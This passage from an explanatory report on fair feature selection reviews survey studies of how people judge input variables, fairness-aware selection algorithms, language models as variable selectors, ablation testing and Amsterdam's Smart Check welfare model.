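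Respondents also rated each topic on eight properties. Four were the considerations listed at the start of this section, except that respondents now rated relevance separately from whether the variable causes the outcome. The others included whether using the variable could trap people in a vicious cycle and whether it could harm protected groups. A simple model used each crowd worker's ratings to predict whether that person would call the topic fair. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for guessing "fair" every time. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" judgment by about 2.5.

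Since one model worked for most respondents, the researchers conclude that people weigh these properties in similar ways but disagree about the facts, especially about causes. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes. For example, two people may agree that a variable is fair to use only if it causes crime, yet disagree about whether having friends with criminal records causes crime.

This conclusion is probably too hopeful. Someone who dislikes a variable may call it irrelevant for that reason, and the survey cannot show which opinion came first. A separate group rated the properties without being asked about fairness and gave a similar spread of answers, but this does not rule out the problem for individuals. Respondents also agreed least about causes, which are hard to establish. The same disagreements would make it hard for them to agree on a list of admissible variables.

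Fairness ratings also vary with political views. In the 2018 study of process fairness, very conservative workers rated variables as fairer than very liberal workers did, and very liberal workers withdrew their approval more often when a variable increased disparity. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed 329 Americans about eight variables for bail decisions. Average ratings differed by about one point on a seven-point scale between the political extremes, but people of all political leanings ranked the variables in nearly the same order. A survey can therefore show which variables people find least fair, but the point at which a variable counts as unfair depends heavily on who answers.

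### Whose judgment should count

The formula works for any group of respondents, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that crowd workers are the right group to ask. In their 2016 sample, only three of the 100 workers were Black, compared with 51% of the defendants in the data.

Even in a representative sample, the overall result can hide the views of the people most affected. Suppose a survey reaches 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, and a variable mainly hurts the minority. If 95% of the majority and 30% of the minority accept it, overall acceptance is 88.5%. An institution should therefore report each group's answers separately.

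Experience of the decision may also affect how people see a variable. In the bail survey, the about 48 respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanors 0.7 points lower. This is only a correlation, but those respondents may know something about juvenile records that others don't. People with legal jobs or training did not differ significantly from the rest, but there were only about 25 of them, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

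No single group is well placed to judge every aspect of a variable. Caseworkers know how reliably their office records a missed appointment. Welfare recipients know whether they could have avoided missing it, and how it harms them when the city learns about a breakup. Analysts can measure how much a variable improves the predictions. The general public has a claim to a say in which variables courts and public agencies use, because these institutions act in its name. Affected people also have a stake in the result. Borrowers, for example, may favor the variables on which they do well, which is a reason to ask both refused and approved applicants.

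### Criteria written by possible loan applicants

Two studies from 2026 asked people without AI expertise to do work that developers usually do. Both used a well-known dataset that describes 1,000 German loan applicants using 20 variables, including whether the applicant had a telephone.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people, in individual sessions of nearly two hours, which variables matter when checking whether a model's results are fair. The 26 people who approached the task in that way, and whose answers were analyzed, chose six variables on average. Gender and foreign worker status each got 21 votes, age 20, telephone 15, number of dependents 12 and purpose of the loan 10. Developers who use this loan dataset usually check only the first three. One participant called using telephone "just nonsense," and others said that a lender should not judge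 what people want to borrow for.

The 15 votes for telephone in this study were requests to check that the model does not discriminate against people without one. Only three of the 26 participants said they also wanted some variables left out of training, so a lender would be wrong to read most of these votes as demands to drop telephone.

The participants disagreed about priorities. Eight of the 26 did not put gender, age or foreign worker status first, and five did not choose gender at all. Ten changed their ranking after working with different measures of fairness. The four people outside the main analysis instead wanted the model to use only variables that show whether someone can afford the loan.

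In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) had 18 people write their own fairness criteria with help from a researcher and a software tool. The participants wrote 47 criteria, including 18 about how the model should use its variables. Nine people wrote ten rules that excluded variables from training. One rule excluded gender, foreign worker status and telephone. Another participant wanted the lender to drop gender, telephone and loan purpose and rely on savings and salary.

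Eight people wrote more complex rules about how much variables should count. One would let the model receive gender and age but give them no weight, and would require credit history to count more than any other variable. A lender would need to ask what "no weight" means. If the developer fixes the weight of gender at zero during training, a regression comes out the same as one trained without gender, and other variables can still act as proxies for it. If the developer trains the model with gender and removes its influence afterwards, as in the averaging method that UMass describes, the other variables do not become proxies for it.

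The two studies show that people can do this work when they have enough time and support. The 18 participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts. But the studies cannot show how common any view is, because both samples were small and mostly young, and all but one of the 30 people in the larger study had a degree.

### Prejudice and mistaken beliefs

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) objects that process fairness relies on respondents' opinions, so it can bring in hidden discrimination or prejudice. The finding about relevance strengthens this objection. If many people wrongly believe that foreign workers are careless with money, they will consider foreign worker status relevant to a loan and therefore fair to use. An analyst can correct the false belief by testing whether the variable helps predict repayment once the model has the other variables. This test does not help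 when the target itself is biased, as arrests can be, because the data then seem to confirm the prejudice.

People are also bad at guessing how a variable will change a model's results, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that the data can show this, so respondents only have to say whether they would accept a given effect. But their surveys described the effects without giving their size. The share of workers who accepted race as an input doubled when they imagined that it would improve accuracy. In the COMPAS data, race and the other variables added little accuracy to a model that already used prior offenses and age. Many of those workers might have rejected race if they had known how small the gain was.

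Information about a variable's effects can also make people more willing to accept its use. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, found that many people say they prefer models that do not use race or gender. But respondents no longer saw excluding these attributes as a moral requirement when doing so made marginalized groups worse off. The change was about as large among computer scientists and lawyers as among the general public. Researchers would not detect this change by asking only whether race is fair to use.

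Offering the information may not be enough, because some people would rather not have it. The Amsterdam School of Economics' *bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes research on hiring by Rabinovitch, Vu and Shalvi. Participants often avoided learning candidates' race or gender, even though they knew this would make their decisions more biased and less accurate. A consultation should therefore put the measured effects in the question itself, so that every respondent reads them.

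### A consultation procedure

A bank, agency or hospital could combine a survey with a few longer sessions. The survey is cheap. Respondents to the one about bail took about five minutes and received £0.80 each. The longer sessions cost much more but reveal reasons and misunderstandings that a survey misses.

1. **Prepare a short list.** Remove variables that the law forbids, and those that predict the target only by revealing a protected attribute. Describe each remaining variable as the model will receive it. Aim for no more than about 15 variables, so that each person can judge all of them.
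2. **Hold sessions with about 20 affected people.** Include some whom past decisions went against. Ask which variables worry them, why, and whether they want each one excluded or only checked for discrimination. Add any variable or group that the developers overlooked.
3. **Survey the public and affected people separately.** With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 16, the number of non-white workers in the 2016 survey, it is about 25 points. Recruit extra people from small groups that the model could harm.
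4. **Ask before and after showing the effects.** Respondents first judge each variable without any information about its effects. They then see what happens when the developers retrain the model without it, in numbers of people and for each group, and judge it again. Ask for a reason each time.
5. **Sort the disagreements.** If people disagree about a fact, such as how reliable a record is, look for evidence and show it to them. If they still disagree, treat the question as a moral one.
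6. **Decide by a rule set in advance.** For example, the institution could drop any variable that fewer than half of any group accept after seeing its effects, unless a named manager gives a written reason to keep it. Tell the participants what the institution decided and why.

Because process fairness describes whole sets of variables, the last step should compare sets. Here are invented results for a lender.

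| Variables | Public who accept all of them | Refused applicants who accept all of them | Good borrowers wrongly refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record, debts and income | 84% | 78% | 90 |
| The same, plus months in current job | 71% | 52% | 86 |
| The same, plus telephone | 49% | 31% | 85 |

Including the telephone variable saves one good borrower in 1,000 from being wrongly refused, but many people who accepted the other variables reject it, so the lender should drop it. Months in the current job is harder to decide on. Including it saves four good borrowers in 1,000, but a quarter of the refused applicants accept the first three variables and not this one. Their reasons could help the lender decide. If most of them say that the variable penalizes people who changed jobs after having children, the lender can try total months employed over five years instead and ask them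 again.

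## What selection algorithms can do and what people must decide for them

The lender in the previous example compared three sets of variables. With 20 candidate variables, it could form more than a million sets, too many to test by hand or ask about in a survey. Developers usually use an algorithm to search through them.

### Filters, wrappers and embedded selection

*LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) divides the ordinary selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded selection. A filter ranks variables by a statistic that links each one to the target, such as correlation, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It is fast because it runs before the final model is trained, but a simple filter may keep two variables that carry the same information.

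A wrapper trains the model on many sets of variables and keeps the set that predicts best. A common version starts with no variables and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the predictions most.

Embedded methods select variables during training. The best-known example is the LASSO, a penalized regression that removes weak variables from the model by setting their coefficients to exactly zero.

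All three methods judge a variable only by how well it helps predict the target. If group membership is not among the candidates, each method will tend to keep a variable like neighborhood in the earlier example, which predicted repayment only by revealing a person's group. A variable that doubles a disparity gets the same score as an equally predictive one that leaves the disparity unchanged. Any effect on fairness is accidental, which may explain why the filters tested in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

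### Subtracting a penalty for unfairness

The simplest correction is to change the score. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, add variables one at a time, as a wrapper does, but look for the highest value of

accuracy − weight × unfairness.

Accuracy here is the AUC, and unfairness is whichever group disparity the developer chooses to measure. Suppose a lender wants to add one of two variables to its model. The model would have an AUC of 0.78 and an unfairness of 0.12 with variable 1, and an AUC of 0.76 and an unfairness of 0.04 with variable 2.

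| Weight | Score with variable 1 | Score with variable 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.76 | Variable 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.768 | 0.756 | Variable 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | Variable 2 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.72 | Variable 2 |

Variable 1 is better by 0.02 on AUC but worse by 0.08 on unfairness, so it is the better choice only when the weight on unfairness is below 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. A weight of 0.25 means the lender would give up 0.01 of AUC to reduce unfairness by 0.04.

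The four numbers in the example come from the lender's records, but the weight can't be found in any data. Developers normally set a weight like this by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on new records. That method would nearly always choose 0 here, because the penalty is meant to sacrifice some accuracy. The lender could instead estimate the losses from each wrong refusal, but someone would still have to decide how much an applicant's loss matters relative to the bank's.

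The weight's meaning also depends on the measure of unfairness. If the lender measures the gap in false negative rates instead of approval rates, the two variables might score 0.06 and 0.05. The choice would then flip at a weight of 2.

Belitz and colleagues tried five weights between 0 and 4 with six measures of unfairness, three kinds of model and four datasets, one of them simulated. For most combinations, as the weight rose, the unfairness measured in the formula fell and the algorithm chose sensitive variables less often. Accuracy also fell, roughly in proportion. In a few combinations, unfairness was low from the start, and raising the weight changed neither unfairness nor accuracy.

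Zawad and Washington (2024), in *Evaluating Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, decided in advance to give accuracy and fairness equal weights of 0.5. They ranked the variables separately for men and women, averaged the two rankings, and then looked for the number of top variables that gave the best combined score. They measured fairness by how close the model came to flagging men and women for a disease equally often. In 6,611 records on coronary artery disease, the ratio between the two rates rose from 0.82 to 0.86, where 1 means the rates are equal. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of sick and healthy people whom the model classifies correctly, rose from 69.6% to 71.0%.

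The gain in accuracy may be due more to the baseline, a simple ranking by correlation, than to fairness. The measure is also questionable in medicine, because a perfect diagnosis would fail it if men have the disease more often than women.

### Dividing accuracy and discrimination among the variables

When variables overlap, a single score for the whole model does not show which of them produces a disparity. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give each variable one number for accuracy and another for discrimination, without training a model. They first define both numbers for sets of variables. Let S be a set, R the remaining variables, A the protected attribute and Y the outcome. The accuracy coefficient is

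I(Y; S | A, R),

which is the information about the outcome that would be lost by removing S. The discrimination coefficient is a product:

SI(Y; S, A) × I(S; A) × I(S; A | Y).

The first factor is the information about the outcome that S shares with the protected attribute. The second is how much S reveals about a person's group, and the third is how much it still reveals among people with the same outcome. If any factor is zero, so is the product. A variable unrelated to the outcome therefore does not count as discriminatory, however clearly it reveals the group.

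Khodadadian and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members, to go from measuring sets of variables to measuring single ones. It averages what a variable adds over every order in which the variables could join the set. In an earlier example, neighborhood and bank revealed a person's group only when combined. Whichever joins first adds nothing, and the second adds all the discrimination that SeqSel would miss, so each is assigned half of it.

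A variable's final score is its accuracy value minus α times its discrimination value. Khodadadian and colleagues calculated both values for five variables in the COMPAS data, using the records of 5,334 Black and white defendants. The ranks in the table come from applying the formula to their figures with two values of α.

| Variable | Accuracy | Discrimination | Rank if α = 1 | Rank if α = 7,000 |
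|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offenses | 0.0361 | 0.0000050 | 1 | 2 |
| Length of stay in jail | 0.0183 | 0.0000023 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 0.0179 | 0.0000061 | 3 | 5 |
| Gender | 0.0042 | 0.0000017 | 4 | 3 |
| Degree of the charge | 0.0017 | 0.0000014 | 5 | 4 |

The accuracy values are thousands of times larger than the discrimination values, so a developer who set α to 1 because it looked neutral would in effect ignore discrimination. Age drops to last place once α exceeds about 3,400. The paper leaves the choice of α to the user.

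The researchers also retrained a model repeatedly, leaving out one variable each time. Removing age or prior offenses most reduced the difference between the racial groups' predictions, as the discrimination values had suggested. But prior offenses are also the most useful of the five variables, and respondents in the 2016 survey accepted them more widely than any other variable. The two numbers measure this conflict precisely, but people must decide how to resolve it.

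The third factor also relies on the recorded outcome being true. A variable may track biased arrests so closely that, among people with the same arrest outcome, it gives no further information about race. Its discrimination value is then zero, even though it passes the bias into the predictions.

Calculation is another limit. An exact Shapley value requires every possible set, which is manageable for five variables but not for a long list.

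### Searching for a range of trade-offs

A developer who cannot justify a weight can instead use the algorithm to find a range of trade-offs. One set of variables dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on at least one. The sets that no other set dominates make up the Pareto front. In the lender's example, variable 1 is more accurate and variable 2 is fairer, so neither dominates the other and both would be on the front.

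Researchers often search for the front with a genetic algorithm. It represents each set as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each variable, and trains a model on the variables each string selects. It then combines the better strings in pairs, occasionally flips a digit, and repeats this for many rounds.

Rehman, Nadeem and Malik (2022) applied this to the German credit data and US census income data in *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. They measured the gap between men and women in positive predictions, and F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The table shows the two ends of the front for two of their six experiments.

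| Data and model | F1 and gap, most accurate set | F1 and gap, fairest set |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 0.86 and 0.09 | 0.82 and 0.00 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 0.72 and 0.18 | 0.001 and 0.0007 |

The fairest income model treats men and women alike because it makes the same prediction for nearly everyone, and it identifies almost no high earners. The German result is probably no more useful, although it looks much better. In that dataset, 700 of the 1,000 applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would give an F1 of 0.82 and a gap of zero.

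Brookhouse and Freitas (2023), in *Fair Feature Selection*, avoid such results by measuring accuracy as

√(sensitivity × specificity),

which is zero for any model that gives everyone the same answer. They compared a Pareto search with a lexicographic search, which puts the goals in order. The lexicographic search picks the more accurate of two sets unless their accuracy differs by no more than a small tolerance, in which case it picks the fairer one. With the tolerance of 0.01 that they used, it would choose variable 1 in the lender's example, because the AUCs differ by 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.03 it would choose variable 2. The tolerance does much the same job as the weight, and somebody has to set it too.

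They tested both searches on 21 problems from seven datasets, each problem pairing a dataset with one protected attribute. To make the results comparable, they used the same priority rule to pick one set from each Pareto front. The lexicographic search was more accurate in 18 of the 21 problems, and the two searches did not differ significantly on any of four fairness measures. They explain that much of the Pareto search goes into sets that nobody would choose. The evidence is weaker than the number of problems suggests, since 12 of the 21 come from two small datasets about students.

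The Pareto search also left more work for people, because it returned a total of 100 to 450 sets per problem and a manager would need some rule for choosing among them. The lexicographic search returns only one answer, but the Pareto search lets the manager see what they would have to give up for a smaller disparity before deciding.

An algorithm can also create new variables. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a method by Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan that combines existing variables, drops the sensitive originals, and then searches for sets that are both accurate and fair. On three datasets it was more accurate than other fairness-aware methods and about as fair or fairer. One of the institute's examples is age divided by gender. A lender that used this variable would still be using age and gender, so dropping the original columns would not satisfy a legal ban on sex as an input.

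### Automated machine learning

With automated machine learning, or AutoML, the user supplies a dataset and a target, and the software chooses the variables, the type of model and its settings. According to *FairAgent* (2025), well-known tools such as H2O AutoML typically have no built-in checks for fairness. Researchers have begun to add them. *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025), for example, treats selection as a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to make them while trying to reduce bias.

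Simões and Correia (2026) report the more detailed test in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*. They ran a genetic algorithm on data about incomes, credit card defaults and bank marketing, first to maximize performance alone and then with a weight of 0.8 on performance and 0.2 on fairness. They chose 0.8 because it gave the best trade-off in preliminary experiments, but deciding which trade-off is best requires a judgment about how much fairness matters relative to performance.

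The paper reports that fairness improved by 14.5% on average and performance fell by 9.4%. But the changes in its main results table average about 10.5% and 11.5%, which makes the trade-off look less favorable. The results also differed greatly between datasets. In the credit card data, the largest gap between subgroups in positive predictions fell from 0.49 to 0.34, but the share of defaulters the model found also fell, from 37% to 26%. In the income data, the same gap hardly changed.

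The fairness score averaged three measures, so one could get worse while the others improved. One of the three, which compares how well the model ranks people in different subgroups, got worse in two of the three datasets. The algorithm could also select protected attributes, and it often kept them in the credit card data.

### Language models as selectors

A language model can rank variables without seeing any data. Jeong and colleagues gave language models only the variable names and a description of the task, and asked them to score each variable from 0 to 1, rank all the variables, or choose one at a time. On 14 small datasets, including German credit and COMPAS, GPT-4 chose variables about as well as standard methods such as the LASSO. Smaller models were less reliable. The researchers suggest that language models could also help decide which data to collect. They measured how well models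 trained on the chosen variables predicted, but not how those models treated different groups.

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, are less optimistic. They used 18 datasets, keeping six for the final comparison, and found that ordinary selection methods generally led to better predictions than language models did. When both could keep about a third of the variables, an ordinary method reached an average AUC of 0.89 and a specially trained language model reached 0.80. The trained model had only 7 billion parameters. A model ten times that size came closer to the ordinary methods but kept 61% of the variables. Both are much weaker than the strongest current models, so the gap may not apply to those. This study also reported no measure of group fairness.

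One of its experiments still matters for fairness. The researchers swapped the column names in a house-price dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter model still chose partly by name. It selected none of the columns it had chosen under the correct names, and the final model explained 54% of the variation in price, down from 89%. Real databases also contain misleading names, such as Rotterdam's label for the variable that recorded only whether a comment existed. A language model that sees only such a name would be evaluating information that the column doesn't contain.

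In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write programs for seven prediction tasks, such as judging creditworthiness, and let them choose the inputs. The programs used the available sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age, in about 88% of cases. The models discarded some inputs. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favorite color. A general instruction to avoid biased code did not solve the problem, even though the models could usually recognize sensitive attributes in a program when asked.

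Bui and colleagues count every such use as bias. That is too broad, because a model that uses a protected attribute can be better calibrated for a minority. They also did not run the programs to measure disparities, and a program that replaced race with postal code would count as unbiased. The finding is still serious for a lender, because using race as an input is illegal whatever its effects. The safest approach is to delete forbidden columns from the list before giving it to a language model.

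*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) measured group fairness in language models that make predictions from tables and case notes. Telling the models which variable was most predictive had mixed effects. For one large model trained on the task, adding this hint to summaries of the notes almost quadrupled the largest gap between groups.

### What automation does well

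Despite these problems, algorithms are useful for helping people choose variables. In each run, Brookhouse and Freitas's algorithms could examine about 5,000 sets of variables, training several models for each. No team of people could do that by hand, and they would never think of some of the better sets.

Algorithms can also find variables that are predictive only in combination. Khodadadian and colleagues describe an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two yes-or-no variables is "yes." If each variable is "yes" half the time, neither helps predict the outcome alone, but together they predict it perfectly. A person or a simple filter judging the variables separately would reject both. A genetic algorithm can find the pair because it tests sets of variables together.

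An algorithm also applies the same rule to every variable, whereas a manager may defend a familiar variable on weaker evidence than they would require for a new one. If the rule uses a fixed weight and that weight is wrong, other people can see it and object.

### What every method takes as given

People have to make at least five decisions before any of these searches can start.

- The target. The search treats it as correct, even if it is only a stand-in, such as arrests for crime.
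- The groups. Zawad and Washington measured fairness only between men and women. Simões and Correia compared every combination of the protected attributes they listed, but disability was not on the list.
- The measure of disparity. Equal approval rates and equal error rates can require different variables.
- The weight, or whatever takes its place. This may be α, a tolerance, or a manager's choice from a Pareto front. A lender that instead asks for the most accurate set with a disparity below 0.05 has to justify the 0.05.
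- The list of candidates. An algorithm can combine the variables it receives, but it cannot tell how the institution obtained them.

People should make these decisions before they see which variables each option selects. Otherwise they can adjust the weight until the algorithm returns the set they already wanted.

### How a selection fails

A selection that changes when the sample does is a warning sign. A developer can check for this by drawing 100 random samples from the records, running the selection algorithm on each, and counting how often it chooses each variable. If it chooses repayment record 98 times and telephone 40 times, the case for telephone is weak. The count can mislead when two variables are near duplicates, such as neighborhood and school district, because the algorithm may choose each in about half of the samples. Swapping one for the other hardly changes the predictions,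 but it may change the reasons the lender gives refused applicants each time the lender repeats the selection. In Simões and Correia's experiment, the choice of variables varied more between runs when fairness was part of the goal.

A disparity can also move to a group that nobody measured. Suppose a lender asks for equal approval rates for men and women, and the selection algorithm replaces months in the current job with use of the lender's app. Men and women are equally likely to use the app, but older people are less likely to, so the change can lower approval rates for older applicants.

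| Approval rate | Men | Women | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 60% | 50% | 57% | 53% |
| After the search | 56% | 56% | 66% | 46% |

The gap that the lender measured has disappeared, but the gap between age groups has grown from 4 points to 20. The algorithm did not penalize this increase because its formula did not include age. A lender should compare results for every group on which it has data, including groups left out of the formula.

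Small samples make all of this harder, especially for minorities. One of Zawad and Washington's datasets covered only 83 people, and the model used their typing to detect Parkinson's disease. The ratio between men's and women's rates of positive predictions went from 1.18 ± 0.40 to 0.98 ± 0.21. These ranges overlap so much that the apparent improvement may be due to chance, and balanced accuracy fell from 83% to 76%.

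The same would be true of the lender's choice between variables 1 and 2 if its data included only 40 minority applicants. If about half of them are approved, the margin of error on their approval rate is about 15 percentage points, nearly twice the difference in unfairness between the two variables. Searching through thousands of sets of variables makes this worse, because the search tends to pick a set whose disparity looks small by luck. The lender can estimate the real disparity from records the search never used, but with only 40 minority applicants, it has few to set aside.

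## Testing the chosen variables and recording the decision

The figures that support a set of variables come from past records, whether a person or an algorithm proposed the set. Before relying on the set, an institution needs to test it on people who are not in those records and write down why it chose this set over the alternatives.

### A test procedure

The basic test is ablation, which means retraining a model without one or more variables to see what changes. Black and colleagues asked lending staff how they reduce disparities. Most of those who answered relied on the simplest version of ablation, "drop-one," which removes one variable at a time. Several of them thought it no longer worked for complex models. One likely reason is that near duplicates, such as neighborhood and school district, can stand in for each other. A fuller procedure has five steps.

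1. Train the model on several sets of variables: every lawful candidate, the proposed set, the proposed set without each variable, and the proposed set without each family of related variables. Keep the training records and the algorithm the same.
2. Compare the errors in each group, in numbers of people as well as percentages.
3. List the individuals whose result changes from one set to another, and read some of their files.
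4. Repeat the comparison on newer records that played no part in training the models or choosing the variables.
5. Run a limited pilot. At first the model should only produce scores that nobody acts on, while staff work as usual. If the results hold up, let it affect a small number of real cases, under a stopping rule written beforehand.

### Nearly equal accuracy, unequal burdens

Suppose a city has thoroughly reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen benefit claimants, so it knows who was entitled to their payments. The claimants form two groups of 5,000, with 4,500 entitled people in each. Set A has four input variables: missed appointments, reminders to supply documents, type of household and number of addresses in the past five years. Set B leaves out the number of addresses.

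| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags among entitled people, group 1 | 540 of 4,500 (12%) | 585 of 4,500 (13%) |
| Wrong flags among entitled people, group 2 | 900 of 4,500 (20%) | 675 of 4,500 (15%) |
| Missed cases among people not entitled | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Total errors | 1,840 | 1,860 |
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 81.4% |

Accuracy is almost no help in choosing between the two sets, because a model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, better than either. The sets differ in who bears the errors. Set B leads to investigations of 180 fewer entitled people but misses 200 more wrong payments. It also reduces the gap between the groups from 8 percentage points to 2, partly by wrongly flagging 45 more people in group 1.

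If one wrongful investigation is as bad as w missed cases, set B does less harm overall when 180w is greater than 200, which means w is above about 1.1. A city whose investigators visit people's homes might set w at 2 and choose set B. A city that only sends a letter asking for a missing form might set w at 0.5, and then the smaller gap between the groups would be the only reason to choose set B. Someone has to choose w, decide how much the gap matters, and give reasons for both.

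Set A flags 2,040 people in total and set B flags 1,660, so part of the difference may come from the cutoffs rather than the variables. If the city has enough staff for 1,700 reviews, it should adjust both cutoffs to flag 1,700 people and compare the sets again.

Suppose that 1,360 people are on both lists. Set A flags 680 people whom set B does not, and set B flags 300 whom set A does not. For these 980 people, the result depends on the choice of variables. Set A gives the right answer for 500 of them and set B for 480, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the files may reveal a pattern that the comparison of the two groups did not show. If many of the 300 are single parents, for example, dropping the addresses has moved some of the burden onto them.

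### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through most of these steps with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. Investigators could request bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

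The model used 15 variables, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postal code. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register lists the general sources: the population register for address and housing information, and the income department for information on income, assets and past benefits.

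The list was originally longer. In late 2021 the developers presented their plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a website where the city describes its projects. The developers removed age and other variables. In March 2022 the council nevertheless advised the city to end the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify using so much personal data.

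The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labeled more than half of them "investigation worthy," whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model's results differed by nationality.

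| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Three of the measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that flags on Dutch applicants were less reliable. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they, by contrast,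 wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers then reweighted the training records. Among cases that had needed an investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. But the original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap was wider after the reweighting. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

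In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's register entry, but between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded in its final evaluation that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the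 pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council later agreed. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city estimated that the project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city had found in its own test to be biased.

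### How much of this came from the variables

The first test shows that a short list of variables without protected attributes or postal codes can still produce very unequal errors across groups. The pilot shows that the list alone does not determine which group those errors disadvantage. The reported fix changed the weights of the training records but kept the same variables, and the bias reversed direction.

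The published comparisons test two ways of weighting the training records rather than two lists of variables, so they cannot show how much any variable contributed. For example, they don't show whether removing age helped or whether using the number of addresses made migrants look riskier. An ablation would have required the city to retrain the model with and without each variable and run every version on the same applicants.

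The pilot also differed from the first test because the model had new weights, the applicants were new, and flags now had consequences. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications, since the model had learned from data in which over half the cases needed investigating. A low cutoff would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

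Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. With numbers like these, it would be reasonable for the city to call the result "inconclusive". A longer pilot could have shown whether the difference was real, but more people would have faced wrongful investigations.

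### Searching for less discriminatory models

Sets A and B show that equally accurate models can select very different shares of each group. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build many such models and then choose one with a smaller disparity, which lawyers call a less discriminatory algorithm. Developers can search for one by varying the input variables, the type of model or its settings.

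Lenders differ widely in how hard they search for fairer models. Some people Black and colleagues interviewed described lenders searching through thousands of models and picking the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2% of the original. Other companies accept no loss in performance. One interviewee had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. Lenders that accept no loss should have to explain why they treat the two cases differently.

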